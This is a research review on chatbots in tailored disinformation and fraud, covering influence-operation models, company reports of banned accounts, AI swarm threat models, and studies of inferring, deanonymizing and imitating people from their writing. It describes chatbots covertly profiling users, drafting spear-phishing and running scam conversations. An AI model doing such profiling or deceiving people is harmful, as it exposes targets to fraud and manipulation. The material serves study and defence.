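# Chatbots in Tailored Disinformation and Social Engineering: The Evidence So Far

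## What tailored deception is and how chatbots could serve it

Tailored deception means fitting a false or disguised message to the person or group who will receive it. Propagandists use it to move opinion, and fraudsters use it to get money, passwords or access. The cost of labour has always limited both, because someone has to learn about the target and write the message. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and can do some of this work. They can write and converse in many languages, and they can guess things about a stranger from a few pages of that person's writing. Since the early 2020s, researchers and AI companies have worried that these abilities would make tailored deception more effective, cheaper or more common.

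### Terms that people often confuse

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to mislead or harm. *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* (Pamment, 2020) defines misinformation as verifiably false content that people share without that intent. A vaccine rumour that someone invents as disinformation can become misinformation when a worried parent repeats it.

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The content need not be false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) leaves truth out of its definition, and Pamment notes that genuine documents can serve an operation if a hacker leaks them at the right moment. The deception is often about who is speaking, whereas open political advertising names its source. A candidate may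 aim an ad at renters in one district, and the ad may even contain a lie, but it carries the candidate's name, so voters can discount it accordingly.

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up money, access or information. Definitions in the *social engineering* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) range from tricking someone out of a password to committing fraud by first winning the victim's trust. Phishing is a form of social engineering that uses what NIST describes as authentic-looking but bogus emails. Generic phishing sends one message to many people, while spear phishing uses a fraudulent message written for one recipient. Phishing differs from ordinary spam, which is unsolicited bulk mail that may advertise a real product.

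Tailoring means changing a message to fit the target's profile, which is what the sender knows or infers about them. It can be coarse, such as translating a text into the target's language, or fine, such as matching one person's sense of humour. Microtargeting is finely tailored persuasion that uses data about individuals or small groups. Emotional targeting means choosing words or a persona to produce a particular feeling, such as affection, fear or anger.

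None of these techniques is dishonest in itself. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on work by the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, traces the idea of tailoring a message to its listener back to Aristotle and describes it as central to marketing. A shop that recommends boots to a customer who buys walking maps is being honest, and so is a charity whose appeal saddens people by describing real hardship. The techniques become deceptive when the sender lies about the facts, who is writing or what the message is for.

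### Before the chatbots

People tailored deception to their targets long before they had language models. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that ran fake social media accounts, used ads heavily in 2015 and 2016. Its staff also posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists and, according to Goldstein and colleagues, sent direct messages to members of each community. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in May 2021, warned about machine-written propaganda. That October, about thirty specialists met to discuss how influence operations might use language models. In the resulting report, Goldstein and colleagues judged with high confidence that propagandists would find the models useful, but said they could not tell exactly how. They guessed that the uses might include cheaper personalised content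 and one-on-one persuasion by chatbot.

### The chain from data to effect

The worry assumes that a deceiver works through a chain of steps. The deceiver collects data on a target, builds a profile, writes a text to fit it, delivers the text, keeps up a conversation and finally gets the target to believe or do something. This idea of a chain comes from computer security, where a defender can stop an attack by breaking any one link. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, proposed applying it to information attacks. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, later built a single ten-link chain for fraud, espionage and influence operations, arguing that people who deceive others online go through much the same steps whatever their goal.

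Collection means reading public posts, searching company registers, or buying or stealing databases. A language model with web access can search and summarise faster than a person, but it cannot read a locked account or find facts that nobody has recorded. Chatbots may also become a source of data, because people confide in them. Kellogg Insight raises the possibility of a chatbot that draws out useful details as it talks.

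A profile used to consist mostly of facts such as age, job, town and purchases. Models add communication-style profiling, which infers traits or preferences from how a person writes. These inferences may be wrong, and a message based on a confident wrong guess can fail where a generic one would have worked.

Chatbots most clearly help deceivers with writing. Goldstein and colleagues describe how investigators used to catch fake accounts by a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error or the same paragraph pasted under many names. A model writes fluently in the target's language and words each message differently, and writing a hundred versions for a hundred readers takes little more work than writing one.

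To deliver the text to the target, the deceiver still needs accounts, phone numbers, web domains, money for ads, a way past the spam filter and, for a public campaign, an audience. Nimmo and Hutchins put getting and disguising such assets at the very start of their chain, before any research on the target. They also separate operations that try to reach particular people from those that "post and pray". A model can help a little with delivery, for instance by writing code that automates posting, but it does not supply followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts that the company had banned, describes posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting accounts was the more likely explanation.

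The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that distribution often costs more than generation. If writing makes up a tenth of a campaign's budget, a machine that writes for free saves a tenth. In spear phishing, by contrast, sending an email costs almost nothing, and the expensive parts are the research and writing, which a model can take over. This gives some reason to expect the technology to matter more for fraud against individuals than for mass propaganda, although this is only an argument about costs.

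Deceiving people through conversation once required a person for every target. A chatbot can answer thousands of people at any hour and adjust its tone as it goes. In one romance scam that OpenAI exposed, an automated "receptionist" handled the first contact, then sent the male targets to a messaging app, where human operators worked alongside more automation.

The model has the least control over the last step. A target may have friends who disagree or a bank that blocks the transfer, and a fraudster also needs somewhere to receive the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that being wrong, or changing one's mind, has more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory.

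### One target, two deceptions

Ana, an invented target, is a 61-year-old retired nurse who was recently widowed. She posts in a public group for her town about her walking club and the closed ward where she used to work. Her sentences are short and dry.

A foreign operator wants people in Ana's country to turn against military aid to an ally. The operator uses a model to search the group's posts, and it picks out Ana as someone who is angry about the hospital and trusts nurses more than politicians. It drafts a post in the voice of another nurse, matching Ana's dry tone, that links the closed ward to the money going abroad. The figures about the ward may be true, but the nurse is invented and the post is meant to make Ana angry. To reach her, the operator still needs an account that the group will admit, a moderator who leaves the post up, and some luck with what the platform shows her.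 If she replies, the model can keep the conversation going for weeks. She may then change her mind because of the conversation or because of something her sister told her, or she may have opposed the aid already. The operator will probably never know which. Changing one person's mind would also achieve almost nothing, so the operator has to solve the same delivery problem for thousands of people.

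A fraudster reading the same posts notices the bereavement and a hospital career that implies a pension. The model drafts an email that seems to come from the pension office, about a payment due to surviving spouses. The email is meant to make Ana feel relief, then alarm because there is a deadline. The fraudster needs Ana's address and a message that gets past the spam filter, but doesn't need an audience. Ana is careful, so she writes back with a question and gets a patient, correct-sounding answer. If she then gives up her bank details, the fraudster knows within the hour that the deception worked, and the money from one success may cover the cost of hundreds of failures. The bank and the police can also count Ana's loss if she reports it.

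### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers know about this chain from controlled experiments, companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and attempts to measure real-world effects.

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, then compare the groups, so a difference between them is good evidence that the message caused it. One experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with 8,221 participants, found that machine-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by people. But researchers deliver the message themselves, usually with nobody arguing the other side, so these experiments don't test the hardest step, which is getting the message to people. Four of the seven experiments in that report's table also had no human baseline,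 so they can't show whether the machine did better than a person would have. In phishing studies, researchers may not steal from their subjects, so they tend to report the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link, which is only a first step towards a loss.

Reports of banned accounts come from the companies that run the chatbots. Their investigators can see what users typed and can match the output to posts on the open web, so these reports are the best evidence of what real offenders try. OpenAI describes one user, probably in China, who uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email that drew on that person's background, apparently to recruit them under cover of a consulting firm. This case shows the chain as far as the writing, but OpenAI could not establish whether anyone sent the emails. Nor could it verify the income of the romance scammers,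 whose messages to the chatbot suggested they made thousands of dollars a day. Offenders who were never caught, or who run a model on their own machines, do not appear in such reports. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and sometimes it has a stake in them. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes false claims about OpenAI among the activity it covers.

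Measures of effect are meant to capture final outcomes, such as losses, votes and changes of opinion. They bear most directly on harm and are the hardest to obtain. Most researchers settle for clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for influence. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) describes how the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston in May 2016. When this came out, he and others considered it a success. Yet fewer than a dozen people had come to one side and about sixty to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo concluded that it is impossible to tell whether the operation succeeded without knowing what the Russians had hoped to achieve.

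### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo's answer was to measure an operation's spread instead of trying to measure changed minds in real time. An operation has to reach people before it can influence them, and outsiders can watch a message pass from one community to the next. His scale has six categories, and an operation can move down it as well as up.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from Nimmo |
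|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting point | A pro-Chinese network used YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the press took it up |
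| 4 | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Russian troll accounts in an article |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google that a Russian state outlet had promoted |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence hacked Democratic Party emails, and after their release senior party staff resigned |

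The ratings are useful for comparing operations, and OpenAI now applies them to its own cases. It rated the data-centre and tariff campaigns in its June 2026 report Category One. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put a fake think tank at the low end of Category Three. But a rating describes an operation's potential impact. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because the invitation told people to bring guns, however few people came. Two operations in OpenAI's February report reached the low end of Category Four by placing articles on regional news sites, though one of them typically drew fewer than ten reactions to a Facebook post.

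The scale also measures only one kind of success. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a conference paper, argues that it suits campaigns designed to go viral but fails for those that work through relationships. The paper quotes an April 2025 call by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, for new measures built around relationships and community integration. A chatbot that spent a month persuading Ana in private messages would rate no higher than Category One, even if it succeeded completely.

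## Three views of the danger

People who write about chatbots and deception mostly agree on the steps that lead from data to effect, but disagree about which step used to hold deceivers back. Some think it was the labour of studying people and writing to them one at a time, so a machine that does this work creates a new kind of threat (the new-threat view). Others think deceivers have always lacked attention and trust, which a model does not supply (the sceptical view). Investigators who study banned accounts mostly find offenders running old schemes with cheaper labour (the cheap-labour view).

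### The new-threat view

One argument for this view starts with psychological research on persuasion, which has found that a message tends to work better when its words or pictures match the recipient's personality, values or motives. Machine learning had already made profiling easy before chatbots arrived, because programs could estimate personality from Facebook likes, posts or card spending. But each version of a message still needed a human writer, so campaigns wrote a few versions for large groups. A language model can write a separate version for each person, given only a short description of them.

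A model might also do the job better than an ordinary person. People tend to write the arguments that would convince themselves, and a model may be less prone to this. It has also learned from far more varied writing than any one author could read. A trained copywriter might still do better, but even an adequate message for every individual would be new. A company or a propagandist could then estimate each person's profile, generate a message, show it, watch the response and revise, all without writers. Since every recipient would see a different text, an auditor could hardly reconstruct what any of them had read. On this view, a powerful form of influence was rare because it took so much labour, and almost anyone can now afford it.

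In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by looking at politics. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. A swarm could map the communities on a network, write to each one in its own slang and about its own beliefs, test many variants of a message and keep the ones that work. It could also stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift the conversation.

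They illustrate their argument about labour with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. A very small share of users saw most of what the agency posted on Twitter in 2016, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows how cost, pace and slow revision limit operations run by people, and they expect AI to ease those limits. A sceptic can read the same result as evidence that voters are hard to influence, whoever writes the posts. The case doesn't show which reading is right, because nobody knows what the agency would have achieved with more labour.

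Schroeder and colleagues describe a harm that doesn't require a perfectly worded message. People judge what is normal partly by how many others seem to agree, and the researchers think this sways them more than evidence does. A crowd's judgement is also only worth trusting if its members judge independently. One operator could use a thousand fake accounts, posing as neighbours with different voices, to make a single opinion look like a consensus, and real people might then repeat it. The same accounts could flood a journalist or politician with abuse that looks spontaneous, until the target withdraws from public life.

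Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to establish who is speaking, and they note that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. Most of the tailoring they describe fits a message to a community, and they mention individual voters only briefly. Their paper therefore supports the claim that cheap labour changes what a propagandist can attempt, but gives less support to the claim that success depends on knowing one person's psychology. The later *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) covers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

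### The sceptical view

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) made the opposite case soon after ChatGPT's release, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) extended it after the 2024 elections. Both are about misinformation and elections, mainly in democracies.

They first argue that people are hard to persuade. Voters come to an election with their own party loyalties, identities and experience. New information usually shifts their beliefs a little in its direction, but seldom changes how they feel about a candidate or how they vote. According to Simon and Altay, people are good at spotting false news, and they more often doubt true news than believe false news.

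The next premise is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Falsehoods were plentiful and easy to produce long before chatbots, yet most people consume few of them, and the minority who consume many seek them out. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen will accept an old photograph with a false caption as evidence. More or better falsehoods would matter if people wanted ones they couldn't already find, but Simon, Altay and Mercier see no evidence that they do.

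Finally, people have limited attention, and most get their news from a few outlets they know. Chatbots make text easier to produce, but they don't make these people easier to reach, and they can't give an unknown account the credibility of the BBC. Simon and Altay conclude that chatbots will matter much less to elections than older influences, such as politicians who are willing to lie.

They also doubt that personalised messages are especially dangerous. In their reading of the experiments, tailored messages have not clearly beaten good general ones, and matching more traits helps less after the first few. Data on individuals are patchy, go out of date and may not measure what the sender needs, as when a campaign guesses at someone's politics from their shopping. A well-fitted message still has to compete for attention, and people dislike messages that seem to draw on too much information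 about them. Campaigns often don't use tailoring tools, because staff lack the skills or prefer their own instincts. Governments and newsrooms can also use tailoring to inform people.

Some of these objections apply more to political parties than to deceivers. Parties have lawyers, budgets and settled routines, which a covert operator may not have. Simon and Altay themselves note that people who produce misinformation have little reputation to lose, and so stand to gain more than newsrooms do from cheap, polished content. Schroeder and colleagues also challenge the hope that honest tailoring will balance the dishonest kind, because honest senders can't impersonate people or exploit their emotions, and platforms often reward outrage over civility. But covert operators, like parties, have to find an audience and overcome its loyalties, so the objections about attention and persuasion still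 apply to them.

Simon and Altay also point out that the disaster many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking that success for stability. That warning is fair, since a quiet year can only show what people did with that year's models. But Simon, Altay and Mercier had published the core of the sceptical argument before 2024 began, and its premises about persuasion and attention come from long traditions of research on campaigns and the media. A better model would still face the difficulty of getting people's attention and persuading them.

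The sceptics have a harder time dismissing the danger of persuasion through conversation. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier dismissed as speculative the idea that chatbots could befriend people and then feed them falsehoods. By 2025 Simon and Altay accepted that talking to a language model can change opinions on contested subjects. They added that researchers had paid people to take part, and that the models seemed to persuade by offering facts and answering particular objections, which might make them better at defending truths than falsehoods. But they admit that a model can still select true facts to support a dubious claim.

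They answer the worry that chatbots could influence people by befriending them with a comparison to romantic partners. There is little evidence that long-term partners change each other's politics, and couples who agree mostly did so from the start. If a spouse can't change someone's vote, a chatbot probably can't either. The comparison is reasonable for votes but much less reassuring about money, because people often trust a partner with their savings regardless of the partner's politics.

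### The cheap-labour view

The third view comes from investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews eight months of abuse. Neither company has presented this view as a single argument, but their general conclusions fit together as one.

Offenders mostly add AI models to familiar kinds of operations. OpenAI finds that they typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. Anthropic describes several influence operations in which people already ran an editorial process and used the model for sub-editing. Offenders also use models for a lot of office work. In one scam, the operators posed as lawyers who could recover money that victims had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. Other offenders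 asked for staff reports, job descriptions and contracts.

The schemes are old too. OpenAI divides a scam into making contact, stirring a strong emotion and taking the money, and notes that swindlers were already using letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. A model can help with the wording at each stage, but OpenAI's investigators think a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, for instance through targeted ads or mass text messages, however much AI the scammers use.

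Anthropic supplies the economic premise, though it was writing about computer break-ins. The attacks it saw used known techniques, but models now did the labour that once distinguished well-resourced groups. Each attack costs less while the gain from each victim stays about the same, so attackers can profit from victims who were once not worth the trouble. They also have reason to make more attempts and give each one less attention.

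The same reasoning applies to fraud. Ana, the invented retired nurse, might once have been safe from a foreign gang because nobody in it could write her language. On this view, people should expect more deception, in more languages, by less skilled offenders and against less wealthy victims. The total harm could be large even if no single message is more persuasive than a competent human swindler's.

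Anthropic's cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of abuse is, because the company says it published the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones. Because it sells a chatbot, Anthropic may also prefer to find that chatbots only speed up old work, but it does not downplay the change. It reports that lone operators have targeted many victims in hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

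### Where the views fit together

Some of the disagreement arises because Simon and Altay are concerned with votes, while much of the cheap-labour case concerns money. Tailored propaganda might rarely change a vote even if tailored fraud empties many bank accounts, because phishing can succeed without changing the victim's convictions. Simon, Altay and Mercier even list scams and identity theft among the problems that alarm about misinformation may overshadow.

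The investigators often sound sceptical about the danger of propaganda. Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, although it had stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The material had the widest reach when it was carried by state broadcasters, which already had audiences.

Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe what swarms could do, whereas Simon and Altay put more weight on what AI has done so far, though they acknowledge that subtle effects may have gone unnoticed and that there is little evidence from authoritarian countries. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written before the 2024 American election, suggested that both camps might be right, since many of the fears were overblown but AI could still change the media in harmful ways.

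The new-threat and cheap-labour views share the premise that labour used to be scarce, and one case can illustrate both. Anthropic describes an operator in China who spoke no Arabic and was targeting Uyghurs in Syria. The operator used Claude to profile individuals by their exploitable vulnerabilities, plan a covert approach in Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they arrived. Claude did the work of a translator and a research assistant, which is cheap labour. It also let the operator attempt personal manipulation that they could not have managed alone, as the new-threat view predicts.

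Simon and Altay think chatbots are unlikely to have outsized effects on elections in the future either, while Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could achieve what human-run operations could not. Their disagreement rests on whether fitting a message to a person adds much to a good general message, and whether saving labour produces more belief or only more text.

### The questions that divide them

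Each of these disputes breaks down into narrower questions that evidence could answer.

| Question | Result that favours the new-threat view | Result that favours the sceptical view | Result that favours the cheap-labour view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a model learn about people from their writing? | Accurate inferences about personality and weak points | Guesses too unreliable to build a message on | Mostly facts that a patient human researcher could find |
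| Does a tailored message persuade better than a good general one? | A clear gain, which grows with a more detailed profile | No gain in changed opinions | Little gain, but text as good as a person's for much less work |
| Does tailored phishing fool more people? | Machine-tailored emails beat generic ones and human experts' | Tailored emails do no better than generic ones | Machine-tailored emails match an expert's at lower cost |
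| Can a chatbot win enough trust to defraud someone? | Chatbots win more trust than human swindlers do | Targets lose interest or become suspicious | Chatbots handle routine talk and people complete the fraud |
| What do influence campaigns use chatbots for? | Profiling, and messages for individuals or small communities | Little that changes how the campaigns work | Translation, rewriting and bulk posting |
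| Do fake reviews and posts sway readers? | Readers take invented voices for independent opinion and follow them | Readers rely on sources they already trust | Machine-written fakes work as well as human ones and cost less |
| Do machine-written campaigns reach and change anyone? | Large genuine audiences and measurable changes | Small audiences and no measurable change | More campaigns, each with the same modest reach as before |

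Researchers can test the new-threat view against the sceptical view by comparing a tailored message with a good general one. To separate the new-threat view from the cheap-labour view, they have to compare a machine's tailored message with a skilled person's. Without that second comparison, an experiment may show that tailoring works, but not whether the machine adds anything except speed. Results also depend on how researchers measure persuasion. Simon and Altay point out that studies which ask people how persuasive they find a message report much larger effects than studies which check whether opinions have changed.

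No single result would refute a whole view. A swarm might still work even if personal tailoring added nothing, because its influence would come from the number of apparently independent voices. Successful phishing would be weak evidence about chatbots' effect on elections, where the sceptics' case is strongest.

Offenders' choices are also evidence. If people who could tailor every message mostly ask for translations instead, they have probably found translation more useful. Habit might also explain it, as it does in the party campaigns that Simon and Altay describe. Fraudsters' choices should be a better guide than propagandists', because fraudsters find out much sooner whether a method works.

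## What a model can learn about a person from their writing

A deceiver can build four kinds of profile from the same few posts. A factual profile records what someone has revealed about themselves or others have published about them, such as their employer or street. A demographic profile covers attributes such as age, sex, occupation and income, which the deceiver may have to guess. A personality profile describes lasting tendencies, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is. A communication-style profile describes how formal, emotional and direct someone's writing is, and which words they choose.

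Suppose Ana, the fictional retired nurse, posts this in her town's group: "Twenty-six years of nights on Ward 7, and they closed it with a press release. Walking club still on for Thursday. Forecast says sun, so bring a coat."

The post states some facts directly, such as where she worked, for how long, and what she is doing on Thursday. A model infers others from associations it has learned from large amounts of other text. People who spent twenty-six years working nights on a ward are often nurses and rarely under forty. Most nurses are women, so a model will probably guess that the writer is a woman, and it would make the same guess if a man had written the post.

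Personality is harder to infer. Ana's long service and regular walking club suggest that she is conscientious and fairly sociable, but plenty of shy people join walking clubs. Her writing style requires the least inference, because the short sentences, plain words and dry joke are in the text itself. But the post doesn't show whether she would trust a stranger who wrote the same way.

### Facts and attributes

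Older author-profiling programs needed training on labelled examples and mostly predicted sex and age. With a general language model, an attacker only has to gather someone's posts and ask for a list of attributes, and the model returns guesses with reasons for each. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the commuter in Melbourne because drivers there use that manoeuvre.

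Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They couldn't ask the users, so they read the comments themselves and recorded what they could work out, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The smallest of the nine models tested scored 51%. The researchers estimated that using a model costs a hundredth as much as using a human reader and takes less than a two-hundredth of the time.

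| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess matched the human answer |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures don't give the chance of guessing any stranger's details correctly, because the researchers chose forums where people tend to mention personal matters and scored only the answers they were reasonably sure of. That left 1,066 answers out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. Nobody knows how often GPT-4 was right about the rest. The human answers could also be wrong, and a model that made the same mistake would have scored a point. The test therefore shows that, at least when there were clues to read, GPT-4 could read them about as well as a careful person with a search engine.

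Deleting the obvious clues gives only limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out names, places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, because local slang and passing references remained. The tool reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points when the writer had stated a personal attribute outright, but by only about 8 points in the hardest cases.

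*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a later system that used several AI agents to build much longer profiles. The paper reports an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, many of them about family and other private matters. Some of these, such as a recent bereavement, would be more useful to a fraudster than age or income.

A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out details that a person's posts leave out. Staab and colleagues thought it unethical to try this on real people, so they had one copy of GPT-4 chat with another that was playing a person with secrets. The questioner's hidden task was to find out where the person lived, their age and their sex, and it guessed correctly 59% of the time. The simulated person may have been more or less guarded than a real one, so the success rate with real people could be different.

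### Naming an anonymous writer

Many people write frankly online because they use a pseudonym. A deceiver who works out who they are can combine everything they have posted with their name, and perhaps their employer, in one profile.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. All of them had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and handles, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

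In a larger test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set the system to answer only if it would be right 99% of the time, it found 45.1% of the accounts. A matching method from before language models, which they adapted for comparison, found 0.1%. Both tests probably overstate the system's performance, since people who publicly link their accounts aren't trying hard to hide.

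The method relies mostly on details people mention, such as their jobs, cities and interests, and much less on their writing style. Lermen and colleagues note that a skilled investigator would use the same clues and that models mainly make the work cheaper, which fits the cheap-labour view.

Models can also do things that few human readers could, such as recognising a forum user from one comment. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or other samples. One of their tests used 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or their authorship, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named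 the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

A model's ability to identify a writer depends on how much of that person's writing was probably in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was given 91 stories by unknown writers and named none of the writers. Fable identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. A researcher, journalist or prolific hobbyist is therefore much easier to identify than Ana, who writes a few posts a month for her neighbours. But the web-search method could still find her from a pseudonymous account if she mentioned Ward 7 and the walking club there.

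An attacker can also tell fairly well which answers to trust. When Fable reported confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. People can't easily undo their exposure, since deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI reword a text gave only partial protection, because clues in the content remained.

### Personality

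Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards worry and low moods. They measure these with questionnaires. To test a model, researchers compare its scores with those from people's questionnaires and calculate a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

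In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer psychological traits from the posts of 1,000 Facebook users who had also completed a 100-item questionnaire. Using each person's last 200 posts, the models produced scores that had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire results. They achieved much of that correlation with only 20 posts. Earlier programs that other researchers had trained specifically for this task averaged 0.37.

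A chatbot infers personality more accurately when it can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange fifteen messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot, without telling them why. Some of the chatbots had instructions to assess the user's personality covertly, others to get to know the user, and the rest to act as an ordinary assistant. The average correlation was 0.44 for the covert assessor, 0.22 for the friendly version and 0.12 for the assistant. People found the covert assessor no less natural or pleasant to talk to than the friendly version. Accuracy also depends on how an operator asks for the scores. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) got more accurate results when GPT-4o filled in a ten-item questionnaire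 on the person's behalf before inferring the traits.

Such a correlation, *r*, can be converted into the chance of correctly guessing from the model's score whether a person is above or below average on a trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Source of the personality scores | Average correlation with the questionnaire | Guesses on the right side of average |
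|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chat (Peters and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| Friendly chat (Peters and colleagues) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook posts (Peters and Matz) | 0.29 | 59% |
| Ratings by Facebook friends (Peters and Matz) | 0.30 | 60% |
| Chat with a covert assessor (Peters and colleagues) | 0.44 | 65% |

So a fraudster could learn very little from Ana's posts about whether she was unusually anxious. But the same weak scores can be useful to someone targeting a large group. Suppose an advertiser has a model's scores for 10,000 Facebook users and picks the 1,000 who seem most extraverted. With a correlation of 0.29, that group's true extraversion would average about half a standard deviation above the norm, roughly the cutoff for the top 30% of users. If extraverts click more often on a certain ad, showing it to this group will pay. About 300 of the 1,000 would still be less extraverted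 than the average user, but the advertiser doesn't need to identify them.

Friends of the Facebook users agreed with the questionnaires about as well as GPT-4 did, which suggests that the weakness doesn't lie only in the models. Only 68 users had ratings from friends, so the comparison is rough. The models were also biased, with scores that were further off for men than for women on several traits. The users were 24 years old on average, so the result may not hold for much older people.

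### Communication style

A model can describe how someone writes from only a few texts. In *I Am No One* (2026), a study of how to disguise a text's author, researchers had a model summarise each writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. They found that five texts were enough for a stable description that distinguished one author from another. But such a description doesn't reveal what kind of message the person would like to receive. Someone who writes curtly to friends may expect a pension office to be formal and polite.

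Reproducing a person's writing style is harder than describing it. A fraudster might want to imitate a style to pose as the target's manager or sister. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models sample reviews by 100 Amazon customers and asked for new reviews in each customer's style. They chose customers who wrote very consistently, which made them easier to imitate. Software then judged whether each new review could have the same author as the samples. Reviews from five of the models passed no more than 2.5% of the time.

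The sixth, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. It reused about 700 sentences word for word with each of two sets of instructions, whereas the customers had repeated only 58 of their own sentences from one group of reviews to another. A hurried colleague may be easier to fool than authorship software, and Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which human readers failed to notice imitations. They also cite a more elaborate attack that fooled such software up to 78% of the time. Their own test shows what an unskilled user could do with early 2026 models.

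For tailored deception, it matters more whether people more readily trust or obey a message written in a style they like. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each of the chatbot's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a notional €10 to donate.

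People trusted the chatbots with pessimistic personalities less, thought them less competent and came away in a worse mood, but donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions. If anything, the pessimistic ones drew slightly more money. People who trusted their chatbot more did give more, but this may only mean that trusting people are generous. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *Sensed but Not Told* that, across both experiments, the changes in style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

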